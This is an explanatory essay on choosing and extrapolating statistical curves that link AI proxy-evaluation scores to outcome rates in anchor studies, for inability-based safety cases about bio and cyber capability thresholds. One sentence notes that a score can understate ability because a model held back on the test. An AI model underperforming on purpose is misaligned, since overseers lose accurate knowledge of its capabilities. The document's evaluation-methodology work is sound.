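# Choosing the curve from proxy scores to outcome rates, and extrapolating it to an AI capability threshold

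## The inference from proxy scores to a capability threshold

Before releasing a new model, AI companies usually test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network on its own. The most direct test would be to let someone try, but that would be irresponsible for the worst harms, and even a safe imitation, such as a laboratory trial with volunteers, is slow and expensive. So developers and outside evaluators mostly use cheap substitutes like question sets and automated puzzles. If the model scores low, they conclude that it also lacks the dangerous capability.

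The inference from proxy scores to a capability threshold depends on how test scores relate to the chance that an attempt at the harmful task succeeds. Researchers can estimate this relation by fitting a curve to the few models that have measurements of both, but the data rarely determine whether the curve should be a straight line, an S-shape, or something else. The choice makes little difference near the measured models, but far from them it can change whether a model counts as safe.

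### What an inability argument claims

The inference is usually part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

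In an inability argument, the simplest kind of safety case, the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even if it or its user tries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument its standard form, with six claims.

1. A red team (people who take the attacker's part) has identified strategies by which users or AI systems could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
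2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further, to pass them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system is able to do.
5. The system will go on failing throughout its deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
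6. The red team can compete with the users and the AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

Curve fitting bears on the second claim. It takes the score as given, so it cannot correct a score that understates the model's ability, whether because the testers prompted the model badly or because the model held back.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because the real ones are too dangerous to run. For the threat of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe, Clymer and colleagues suggest as an example proxy whether the system correctly answers more than 50% of a set of questions about bioweapon development. For the proxy to work, any system that fails must be of no use to the terrorist, but a system that passes may be of no use either. A very easy proxy can therefore support a sound inability argument, for as long as models fail it.

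The 50% score in that example is only illustrative, and nothing in the example ties it to any amount of real-world success. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute address the choice of score more directly. Their template concerns cyberattacks, and one of its threats is a model that raises a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a target system. The template separates the claim that the challenges are good proxies from the claim that the passing mark is in the right place. To support the passing mark, the evaluators would measure how non-experts and apprentices with only internet search score on the same challenges.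 Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in a study may lack the motives and constraints of real attackers. They add that a safety case based on a model's inability loses credibility without reliable data on how much AI help improves people's performance.

They also declined to put a number on the acceptable level of risk, arguing that linking test results to a numerical risk threshold would suggest a rigour that nobody had yet achieved. A fitted curve is narrower than a full risk estimate, since it predicts success at one task rather than the total harm to society, but the same warning applies. An evaluator who fits no curve and clears a model because it scored below the apprentices is also assuming something about how scores relate to success. That assumption is harder to see and criticise when nobody has written it down.

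Setting a margin of safety also requires an assumed relation between proxy scores and real success. Clymer and colleagues want developers to show that a model is far from the dangerous capability, because later improvements in prompting and software tools could close a small gap. But a gap of ten points on a question set could correspond to a trivial or an enormous difference in real success, and developers can't tell which without assuming such a relation. Anthropic once required a sixfold "buffer" in scale between its models and its capability thresholds. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was too immature to support confident predictions about the right size.

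### Whether developers still argue this way

Developers still use inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, but they rely on them less than they did, and for the most capable models the argument has begun to fail. Before its rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which is an inability argument, or if the required safeguards were in place. Announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It did not conclude that the risk is high, because passing these tests does not establish that either.

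Anthropic had also supported an extensive wet-lab trial (one with physical laboratory work). It said the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anyone fitting a curve has the same problem, because the expensive studies test older models, and the model awaiting a decision will tend to score higher than all of them.

Capability thresholds are hard to assess outside biology too. In a February 2026 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research and development, but said that a crossing was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic still accepts that a case against sabotage by misaligned AI systems may at first "rely heavily on capability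 limitations", as long as the risk is merely plausible.

OpenAI can no longer make this argument for its model Astra, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company believes Astra meets the "Critical" threshold in that domain, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its release therefore has to rest on safeguards. A few weeks earlier, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. Safety cases remain a goal at the company, but the guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concern technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents. This is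 roughly what Clymer and colleagues expected in 2024, when they rated inability arguments as strong for weak systems and poor at scaling to powerful ones.

A rule that demands safeguards above a threshold still requires somebody to determine when a model has reached it. Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed common capability thresholds for the industry, and each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants to locate the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.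 Even as the inability argument declines, then, somebody would still have to infer from a convenient score whether a model has a capability that people care about. That inference used to determine whether a developer needed safeguards, but it would now determine when they are due.

### Scores, rates and the curve between them

A *proxy evaluation* is a cheap test that stands in for a threat-relevant task, and an AI model's result on it is the model's *proxy score*. An *anchor study* is an expensive, realistic study, such as a trial with human participants, that directly measures one model's *outcome rate*, the share of attempts or participants that succeed at the threat-relevant task. Each model with both a proxy score and an outcome rate gives one data point for fitting the curve.

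Such anchor points are scarce. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two candidates in biology. In one study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, researchers ran a wet-lab trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, and found no significant effect of AI help on completing a multistage task. As CSIS points out, the first study measured whether people could write a protocol, not whether they could carry it out, so for the threat of an actual pathogen its result is closer to another proxy than to an anchor.

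Fitting the curve requires the counts from each group, because the same odds ratio can correspond to very different outcome rates. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a rate of about 34% with the model, but if only 2% had succeeded, the rate with the model would be just under 9%.

The *decision threshold* is the outcome rate at or above which the model no longer counts as lacking the capability. It is a judgment about how much success society can tolerate, and no amount of curve fitting will supply it. What the curve supplies is the corresponding score. To get it, the analyst writes

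g(p) = a + bx

where x is the proxy score and p the outcome rate. The *link function* g is a transformation of the outcome rate, and the analyst assumes that the transformed rate is a straight line in the proxy score. The data determine a, the height of the line, and b, its slope. The analyst chooses g, and with it the shape of the curve.

The simplest link leaves the rate unchanged. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.003, a model that scores 20 has a predicted outcome rate of 0.02 + 0.003 × 20 = 0.08, or 8%, and a model that scores 60 has a predicted rate of 20%. If the decision threshold is 20%, the line reaches it at a score of 60, which is called the *clearing score*. An evaluator who trusts the line will clear every model that scores below 60.

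For any link g and threshold T, the clearing score is (g(T) − a)/b. The link affects this score both by transforming the threshold and by changing which a and b fit the anchors best. With any link other than the plain one, plotting the outcome rate against the score gives a curve instead of a straight line. The most familiar is the logistic curve, an S-shape running from 0 to 100%.

### Three positions of the threshold

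The *observed range* is the span of proxy scores and outcome rates that the anchor studies cover. How much the choice of link matters depends on where the decision threshold lies relative to the observed outcome rates.

The threshold may lie within the range of outcome rates measured at the anchors. If those rates run from 5% to 60% and the threshold is 30%, there are measured models on both sides of it, and the proxy score at which the rate reaches 30% falls between their scores. Finding that score is interpolation. Curves that pass close to the same anchors cannot differ much in between, unless the anchors are far apart.

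If the threshold is above every observed rate, the anchor studies covered only models too weak to reach it, so the clearing score is higher than any score in the data and the analyst has to extrapolate upward. A curve that climbs too slowly puts the clearing score too high, and the evaluator clears models that have the capability. If the curve climbs too fast, the clearing score is too low and the evaluator holds back models that lack it.

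The threshold may also lie below every observed rate, which is likely when the harm is so grave that even a small chance of success is too much. Small studies measure such low rates poorly. In a trial with 50 participants and a true success rate of 1%, there is about a 60% chance that nobody succeeds. The analyst then has to extrapolate downward, to models weaker than any in the anchor studies, and the dangerous mistake is to choose a curve that drops toward zero too quickly.

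If the outcome rate rises with the proxy score, the verdict depends on extrapolation only when the threshold and the new model both lie beyond the anchors on the same side. A model weaker than the strongest anchor will not reach a threshold far above that anchor's rate. If even the weakest anchor exceeds the tolerated rate, any stronger model exceeds it too, whatever the curve's shape below that anchor.

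### An invented example

The numbers in this running example are hypothetical. A proxy evaluation gives scores from 0 to 100. Researchers have run three anchor studies, each with a different model and 50 participants.

| Proxy score of the model | Participants | Successes | Outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The observed range is therefore 40 to 60 for proxy scores and 10% to 20% for outcome rates. A developer has a new model that scores 88 on the proxy, but no anchor study of it.

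The first case is a decision threshold of 50%. This is well above the observed rates, and the new model's score is well above the observed scores, so the decision depends on extrapolating the curve upward. The model scores 28 points above the strongest anchor, while the anchors span only 20 points. The developer may release the model as incapable if the clearing score is above 88, but not if it is 88 or lower.

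The second case has a threshold of 1%, below all three observed rates. Participants using the model that scored 40 already succeeded ten times as often as the threshold allows, so the new model, which scored 88, exceeds the threshold on any curve that rises with the score. It is harder to say how far below 40 a weaker model, perhaps a small one that the developer wants to release openly, would have to score before anyone could conclude that it falls below the threshold.

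With only fifty participants per study, the true rates may differ from the observed ones, but they are unlikely to differ by enough to bring either threshold inside the observed range. For the weakest anchor, the lower bound of the exact 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count) is about 3%, which is above the 1% threshold. For the strongest anchor, the upper bound is about 34%, which is below the 50% threshold.

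## Candidate curves and what each assumes

An evaluator can fit a curve from proxy scores to outcome rates with formulas that statisticians have long used in dose-response studies, which relate the dose of a substance to the share of subjects who respond. Six of these formulas cover most cases an evaluator is likely to meet. All six have two adjustable numbers, a and b, so none is simpler in that respect. They differ in how one more proxy point changes the predicted outcome rate, and each fits a different explanation of why attempts succeed.

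In the table, exp(y) is the number e raised to the power y, and Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below y. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate.

| Curve | Outcome rate p at proxy score x | Effect of one more proxy point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bx | adds 100b percentage points |
| Log | exp(a + bx) | multiplies the rate by exp(b) |
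| Logistic | 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx))) | multiplies the odds by exp(b) |
| Probit | Φ(a + bx) | moves b standard deviations along a bell curve |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−exp(a + bx)) | multiplies the expected number of lucky breaks by exp(b) |
| Cauchy | 1/2 + arctan(a + bx)/π | moves b units along a bell curve with very heavy tails |

### Why attempts succeed

On the linear curve, every proxy point adds the same number of percentage points to the outcome rate. This would happen if attempts differed in difficulty and the difficulties were spread evenly over some range of scores, so that each extra point made the same number of additional attempts succeed. Outside that range, the formula gives impossible rates, which are negative at scores below −a/b and over 100% at scores above (1 − a)/b. In the invented example, a line through the weakest and strongest anchors, 10% at a score of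 40 and 20% at 60, reaches zero at a score of 20.

The log curve suits a task with a fixed number of obstacles. If each obstacle would independently stop the same share of attempts, and each proxy point removes the same number of obstacles, the rate grows by a constant factor per point, for example doubling every 20 points. The rate never falls below zero, but it passes 100% at a score of −a/b, where no obstacles remain. At that pace, a model with a 20% rate would reach 100% after only about 46 more points.

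The probit and the logistic both describe attempts that vary in difficulty. *Tolerance Distribution*, a page of SAS's statistical software documentation, gives the dose-response version, in which a subject responds if the dose exceeds the subject's tolerance. For an AI model, the proxy score replaces the dose, and an attempt succeeds if the score exceeds the attempt's difficulty. That difficulty depends on everything besides the model, such as the participant's skill, the equipment and luck. If it is the sum of many small influences, it will roughly follow a bell curve, which gives the probit. With a = −3 and b = 0.05, for example, the difficulties have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The outcome rate is then 50% for a model that scores 60, 16% for one that scores 40, and about 2% for one that scores 20.

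The logistic curve assumes that the difficulties follow the logistic distribution instead. Rodríguez points out in *Other Choices of Link* that this distribution is very close to the normal but has heavier tails. The curve's main attraction is that each extra point on the proxy score multiplies the odds by the same factor. With b = 0.05, ten more points multiply the odds by about 1.65, which raises a rate of 50% to 62% but a rate of 2% only to 3.3%.

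The complementary log-log curve follows if lucky breaks arrive at random during an attempt, one break is enough for success, and each proxy point multiplies the expected number of breaks, λ, by the same factor. The chance of getting no breaks is exp(−λ), so the success rate is 1 − exp(−λ). This could describe a cyberattack in which the model searches a network for hours and needs to find only one usable flaw. Of the six curves, only this one keeps its form when it is used for the chance of at least one success in several independent attempts. An attacker who makes ten attempts can expect ten times as many breaks, which raises a by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten.

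A task that a single mistake can ruin, as is common in laboratory work, would need the reverse of this curve. If fatal mistakes arrive at random and each additional proxy point divides their average number by the same factor, the success rate is exp(−exp(−(a + bx))), the log-log curve. Doubling the average number of fatal mistakes squares the success rate, so 10% becomes 1%, then 0.01% after another doubling. Koenker and Yoon (2006) report in *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models* that McCullagh and Nelder, in their standard textbook, call this link inappropriate for rates below 50%. That advice may be wrong for a long laboratory protocol. But an evaluator who adopts the log-log curve should have evidence for it, because at low scores it drops toward zero faster than any other S-shaped curve in the table and is therefore the most likely to place a weak model below the capability threshold.

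The Cauchy curve also describes a spread of difficulties, but one with many extreme values, so a few attempts succeed with hardly any help and a few fail however good the model is. Koenker and Yoon find the curve attractive for data in which some outcomes looked almost certain and then went the other way. They add that recording errors can produce such results. In a trial with volunteers, a participant who already knew the protocol could also produce one.

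At low rates, three of the six curves are nearly identical. With u = exp(a + bx), the log curve gives a rate of u, the complementary log-log curve gives 1 − exp(−u), and the logistic curve gives u/(1 + u).

| u | Log | Complementary log-log | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 500% | 99% | 83% |

So if every anchor has a rate of a few percent, the data can't show which of these three is right. The choice makes little difference for weaker models but a large one for stronger models.

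### How fast the tails fall

When the decision threshold lies below every observed rate, the clearing score depends on how quickly the curve falls toward zero. The linear curve has no tail because it reaches zero. Among the three S-shapes symmetric about 50%, the probit falls fastest, roughly as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance below the midpoint in standard deviations. Far below the midpoint, the logistic falls exponentially, so each equal step down in score divides the rate by the same factor. The Cauchy falls only as 1/d, so a model with a rate of 0.1% is ten times as far below the midpoint as a model with a rate of 1%.

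The next table compares the three curves when each passes through 10% at a score of 50 and 50% at a score of 70.

| Proxy score | Probit | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 26% | 25% | 18% |
| 50 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 0.14% | 3.4% |

At a score of 60, which is between the two fixed points, the probit and logistic curves differ by about one percentage point. The Cauchy curve is seven or eight points lower, which is only slightly more than the standard error of an anchor study with 50 participants (about six points at such a rate). At a score of 10, the Cauchy rate is more than 500 times the probit rate.

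The tails matter only away from the anchors because fitting a and b gives almost any of these curves the right height and slope near the anchors. Further out, the link determines how the slope changes, whatever the values of a and b. Rodríguez notes that the logit and probit links are almost linear functions of each other for rates between 10% and 90%. Even the straight line does well over a narrower range. According to Statistical Horizons, log-odds are almost a linear function of the rate between 20% and 80%, and the approximation fails completely only over a very wide range, such as 1% to 99%.

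Textbook comparisons of links can mislead because they usually measure differences in percentage points. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) finds the logit and probit extremely close once the probit's coefficients are multiplied by 1.7, and the Cauchy and complementary log-log much further away. With that factor, the logistic and probit curves never differ by as much as one percentage point. But three standard deviations below the midpoint, the probit gives 0.13% and the rescaled logistic 0.6%, so an evaluator with a threshold of 0.5% would clear the model using the probit but not the logistic.

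### The scale of the proxy

So far, x has been the raw proxy score, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Other scales are possible, and the choice of scale is a major part of choosing the curve. For example, going from 50% to 55% correct and going from 90% to 95% are both gains of 5 raw points. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, the gains are 0.20 and 0.75, so an analyst who uses log-odds treats the second improvement as almost four times as large as the first.

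The scale also affects how far an extrapolation seems to reach. In the invented example, the gap between the new model and the strongest anchor is 1.4 times the anchors' span in raw points and about twice their span in log-odds.

An analyst who can freely transform the proxy scale can produce any rising curve with a logit link. Hauck (1990), in *Choice of Scale and Asymmetric Logistic Models*, showed this with a well-known dataset that Bliss published in 1935. Three other authors had used the dataset to promote alternatives to the logistic model, arguing that it could not fit asymmetric data. Hauck changed the scale of the independent variable, and logistic models then fitted as well as the proposed alternatives. Calling a relation logistic therefore means little unless the analyst also specifies the scale.

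Raw scores and log-odds differ most at the ends of the scale. A raw score cannot exceed 100, so the predicted outcome rate stops at the curve's value there, which might be 40%. With log-odds and any of the S-shaped curves, the predicted rate approaches 100% as the score approaches 100, and zero as the score approaches zero. Log-odds therefore need care when a model can earn points by guessing or when errors in the answer key keep it from a perfect score.

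*Scalable and robust regression models for continuous proportional data* (2025) argues that there is no reason to prefer the logit (log-odds) for proportions that are not interpreted as probabilities. A proxy score usually fits that description, because it averages over questions of very different difficulty instead of giving the chance of one event.

A third option is a capability scale fitted to many tests at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, and the research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index. They assume that

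score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic function, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The data fix the scale only up to a shift and a stretch, but this does no harm when C serves as the proxy score, because a and b absorb both. With a single benchmark, C is simply the log-odds of the score. With many, a model that is near the maximum on one test can still be distinguished by harder ones.

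The fitted scale also depends on the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% as well as a sigmoid. The line explained 86.8% of the variance in the scores and the sigmoid 86.4%, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which fits the curve to part of the data and predicts the rest. With only one benchmark, using the cut-off line would make the capability scale the same as the raw score. The fits to more than a thousand scores therefore don't show whether raw points or log-odds are the better unit.

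There is some evidence that the fitted scale relates more simply to other measures of ability. Ho and colleagues compared it with the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured in human working time. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of task length explained 85% of the variance, while a line from the log-odds on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75%. A line from the log-odds on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, explained 97%, though only about ten models had both measurements. These comparisons are all within the range of models already measured. A general scale can also miss specialised skill. Several Claude models, for example, scored higher on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and lower on one that uses images. For a biological threat, a narrower set of biology tests might make a better scale, if enough models have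 taken them.

### The harm from a wrong link

Several studies suggest that the choice of link matters little. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* reports that probit and logit models agree perfectly in prediction, and that the Cauchy and complementary log-log also agree very closely. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) reports simulations in which the logit was the wrong model, but its estimates of how a variable affects the outcome hardly suffered. *Linear Model and Extensions* says that even a straight line causes few problems if the only goal is to predict success or failure with a 50% cutoff.

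The logit is also the "canonical" link for yes-or-no outcomes, which means that it simplifies the equations for the best fit. White, Morris and Williamson (2021), in *Covariate adjustment in randomised trials*, constructed a trial in which the treatment had no overall effect, because it helped one subgroup and harmed another equally. After they adjusted for subgroup in a model that ignored this difference, the logit still gave an effect of zero, while the linear link gave a false reduction in risk of 2.8 percentage points and the probit gave one of 0.6 points. This is a good reason to use the logit when comparing groups within an anchor study, but it has no bearing on whether the outcome rate keeps following a logistic curve at scores that nobody has studied.

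Koenker and Yoon wrote their paper to correct the belief that all links are practically the same, which they trace to the similarity of logit and probit. In simulations with 500 observations, a probit fitted to data from a Cauchy model gave estimated success probabilities that were off by 6.5 percentage points on average and 19 at the worst point. A Cauchy fit to the same kind of data was off by 1.6 on average and 5.5 at worst.

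The best-known study of wrong links is Czado and Santner (1992). According to *Generalized Extreme Value Regression for Binary Response Data* (Wang and Dey, 2010), it showed that wrongly assuming a logistic link substantially increases the error in both the coefficients and the predicted probabilities, and that more data do not fix this. Getting the skewness wrong caused more error than getting the tail weight wrong. A link is skewed if its curve approaches 0 and 100% at different speeds, as the complementary log-log does, so fitting a symmetric curve to a skewed relation is the more harmful mistake.

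For an evaluator whose anchors all have low rates, this warning applies to the upper half of the curve, where the logistic and the complementary log-log diverge. But the ranking may not hold for extrapolation downward. The probit, logistic and Cauchy curves all have no skewness, yet they differed by a factor of more than 500 in the tail comparison above.

The harm from a wrong link also depends on the quantity being estimated. *Noncanonical Links in Generalized Linear Models* (Czado and Munk, 1996) compares links on two datasets, one on the age at which girls in Warsaw first menstruated and one on how many bottles people returned for different deposits. Switching from the logit to a better-fitting link changed the predicted rates by about the same amount in both, but it changed the predicted odds far more in the Warsaw data. At low rates, odds and rates are almost equal, and a new link can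 multiply both several times while moving the rate by only a fraction of a percentage point. If the decision threshold is 1% or less, the evaluator should therefore compare links by the ratio of their predicted rates.

### Letting the data choose the shape

Since the right link is unknown, one might add a number that controls the curve's shape and estimate it together with a and b. The simplest version raises the logistic curve to a power, as *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) does. A whole-number power can be read as the number of independent stages in a task, when all must succeed and each has the same logistic chance of success. If a task has four stages and each succeeds half the time, the overall success rate is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

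In 1988 Stukel proposed a family of curves with two shape parameters, one for the upper tail and one for the lower. Both are zero for the logistic curve. Software documentation on Quantargo lists values that approximate the other common links, such as 0.165 for both tails to get the probit, or 0.62 for the upper and −0.037 for the lower to get the complementary log-log. Statisticians have used the family to estimate the dose that carries a given risk, which is the same problem as finding a clearing score, and got better estimates where the logistic fitted the tails poorly. Wang and Dey note that many of the usual vague priors don't lead to a valid probability distribution for the coefficients, so a Bayesian analyst has to supply a more informative prior.

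Wang and Dey prefer links based on the generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians developed to describe maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Writing η for a + bx, the curve is

p = 1 − exp(−(1 − ξη)^(−1/ξ))

As the shape parameter ξ approaches zero, this becomes the complementary log-log. Wang and Dey studied whether a company's customers paid electronically or by conventional means such as cheques. For one group of firm sizes, the logit predicted 472 conventional payments and the complementary log-log 463, but the true number was 410. They concluded that the data were more skewed than the fixed shape of the complementary log-log allows. The extra flexibility creates a problem for safety decisions, because a negative ξ makes the predicted rate exactly zero below a certain score. An evaluator could then appear to have proved that a model is harmless when the result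 comes entirely from a poorly estimated ξ.

Other families vary the weight of the tails. Koenker and Yoon use Student's t distribution, a bell curve whose tails get lighter as its degrees of freedom increase. One degree of freedom gives the Cauchy curve, infinitely many give the probit, and about seven come close to the logistic, according to *Multinomial Link Models* (2023). In one of Koenker and Yoon's examples, on workers who quit their jobs, the best fit had 0.43 degrees of freedom, so its tails were even heavier than the Cauchy's. But the quitting dates came from a simulated hazard process, the kind of mechanism behind the skewed complementary log-log. Student's t curves are all symmetric, so heavy tails may have been the nearest substitute for skewness. *Regression models for binary data with scale mixtures of centered skew-normal link* (2024) offers a family that allows both skewness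 and heavy tails.

The main difficulty with all these families is how much data they need. Koenker and Yoon suggest at least 500 observations for estimating tail weight. Even with 500, and with scores spread over the whole curve, their test distinguished one degree of freedom from two only about half the time. Rodríguez says that distinguishing the complementary log-log from the logit or probit takes extremely large samples. Czado and Munk point out that estimating the shape also makes the other coefficients less certain. The invented example has 150 participants at only three proxy scores. A curve with one shape parameter could pass through all three anchors exactly, leaving no data to check the fit, and a curve with two could do so in infinitely many ways.

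Testing the logit against a wider family doesn't solve this problem. Czado and Munk showed that when the data contain little information about the curve's shape, the usual tests will probably fail to reject the logit even if the true rates are far from the logistic curve. In very large samples, the tests reject it over differences too small to matter. If a developer tests the logistic curve on three anchor studies and finds no evidence against it, that result gives the curve almost no support.

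With so few anchors, most of the information about the curve's shape has to come from elsewhere, and some of it may be easy to obtain. Devidas, George and Zelterman (1993), in *Generalized logistic models for low-dose response data*, fitted a logistic curve raised to a power to cancer rates in mice and used it to estimate the risk at low doses of a carcinogen. Their extrapolation errors shrank when they included prior knowledge of the cancer rate among unexposed animals. In a trial of AI assistance, the group with only internet search corresponds to the unexposed mice. Its success rate is roughly the value the curve should approach for models too weak to help anyone.

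## Fitting several curves to the same anchors

Each of the six curves has two adjustable numbers, so an analyst can fit each one exactly to two anchors. In the invented example, the natural choice is the outer pair, 10% at a score of 40 and 20% at 60. The middle anchor, 14% at 50, can then be used to check the curves, and their forecasts for the new model, which scored 88, show how much they differ when extrapolated.

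### Forecasts for the new model

The logistic curve is the easiest to work out by hand, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor for every extra proxy point. A rate of 10% means odds of 1/9, and a rate of 20% means odds of 1/4. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 9/4, or 2.25, over the 20 points between the anchors, and by a factor of 1.5 (the square root of 2.25) over every 10 points. In the notation of the link function,

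b = ln(2.25)/20 = 0.0405

a = ln(1/9) − 40b = −3.819

At a score of 50, the odds are 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, a rate of 1/7, or 14.3%. The new model is 28 points above the stronger anchor, so its odds are 1/4 × 1.5^2.8 = 0.778, and its predicted outcome rate is 0.778/1.778, or 44%. A rate of 50% means odds of 1, four times the odds at a score of 60. The odds grow fourfold over 10 × ln(4)/ln(1.5) = 34.2 points, so the clearing score is 60 + 34.2 = 94.2.

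The other curves work the same way but use a different transformation instead of the log-odds. The analyst transforms 10% and 20%, draws a straight line through the two results, reads off the line's height at the score of interest, and reverses the transformation to get a rate.

| Curve | Rate at 50 | Rate at 88 | Clearing score, 50% threshold | Clearing score, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
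| Linear | 15.0% | 34% | 120 | 22 |
| Probit | 14.4% | 41% | 98.3 | −7.5 |
| Logistic | 14.3% | 44% | 94.2 | −19 |
| Complementary log-log | 14.2% | 47% | 90.2 | −23 |
| Log | 14.1% | 53% | 86.4 | −26 |
| Cauchy | 13.4% | 75% | 76.2 | −298 |

At a score of 50, all six curves come within about one percentage point of the observed 14%. At a score of 88, they range from 34% to 75%. If the threshold is 50%, a developer who uses any of the first four curves may release the model as incapable, while one who uses the log or the Cauchy curve may not. The straight line reaches 50% only at a score of 120, which is off the scale, so on that curve even a model with a perfect proxy score would count as incapable.

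Passing the curves through the outer anchors keeps the arithmetic simple and changes little. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, chooses the a and b that make all three results most probable, and it gives a logistic clearing score of 94.1 instead of 94.2. A ceiling on the outcome rate would matter more, because a curve that levels off below 50% has no clearing score.

With the 1% threshold, only the line gives a clearing score that a model could actually have. For a small model that scores 15, the line predicts an outcome rate of −2.5%. The standard fix is to treat negative rates as zero, as McFadden (1976) does in *Quantal Choice Analysis* by giving the linear model cut-offs at zero and 100%. The small model then looks completely harmless. On the other five curves, a model that got every proxy question wrong would still have a predicted outcome rate between 1.5% (probit) and 4.9% (Cauchy),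 so no score is low enough to clear a model. That may be right if people with only internet search already succeed more than 1% of the time.

The log-log curve, which suits long protocols that a single mistake can ruin, comes closest to the line. It predicts 38% at a score of 88 when fitted to the same two anchors. Its clearing scores are 107 for the 50% threshold and 1.3 for the 1% threshold.

### Why the straight line clears the most models

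The line gives the highest clearing score for both thresholds, which follows from the shapes of the curves. A curve is convex where it gets steeper as the score rises. If a straight line passes through two points of a convex curve, the curve lies on or below the line between those points and on or above it elsewhere.

The new model illustrates the proof. Let f be any curve that passes through the two outer anchors and is convex from 40 to 88. The score 60 lies between 40 and 88, and as a weighted average of the two it is

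60 = 7/12 × 40 + 5/12 × 88

Because f is convex, its value at 60 is at most the same weighted average of its values at 40 and 88:

20% ≤ 7/12 × 10% + 5/12 × f(88)

Solving for f(88) gives f(88) ≥ 34%, and 34% is exactly the line's forecast. The general case has the same form. For anchors at x₁ and x₂ and a new score x above both, let t = (x − x₂)/(x − x₁). Convexity gives

f(x₂) ≤ t f(x₁) + (1 − t) f(x)

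For the straight line L, this inequality is an equality. L also agrees with f at both anchors, so f(x) ≥ L(x). The same argument works for a score below both anchors, with the weaker anchor in the middle position.

If the true relation is convex, the line underestimates the outcome rate on both sides of the anchors. The clearing score is therefore too high on either side, and the developer clears models that are over the threshold.

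The log curve is convex everywhere. The probit, logistic and Cauchy curves are convex up to an outcome rate of 50%, and the complementary log-log curve up to 63%. The proof therefore covers both thresholds in the example, except for the Cauchy forecast at 88. The Cauchy curve passes 50% at a score of 76 and flattens afterwards, but by then it is 22 percentage points above the line, and it stays above the line for the rest of the scale.

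Within the range of the data, a straight line is often the modest choice many analysts consider it to be, one that assumes little. Battey, Cox and Jackson, in *On the Linear in Probability Model for Binary Data*, recommend it for some purposes because its slope translates directly into numbers of people. They suggest checking the line by counting the fitted values that are impossible as probabilities. When they fitted a line to data on college enrolment among 9,043 young Americans, 394 fitted values were out of range, compared with the 396 expected if the line were correct. The line also passes this check in the invented example, where the fitted values at the anchors are 10%, 15% and 20%. But Battey and colleagues note that the logistic form may hold under a wide range of future conditions that a line excludes, and a new model with a much higher or lower score is such a condition. McFadden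 is more critical of the line and calls its estimates "extremely sensitive to specification error in the response curve".

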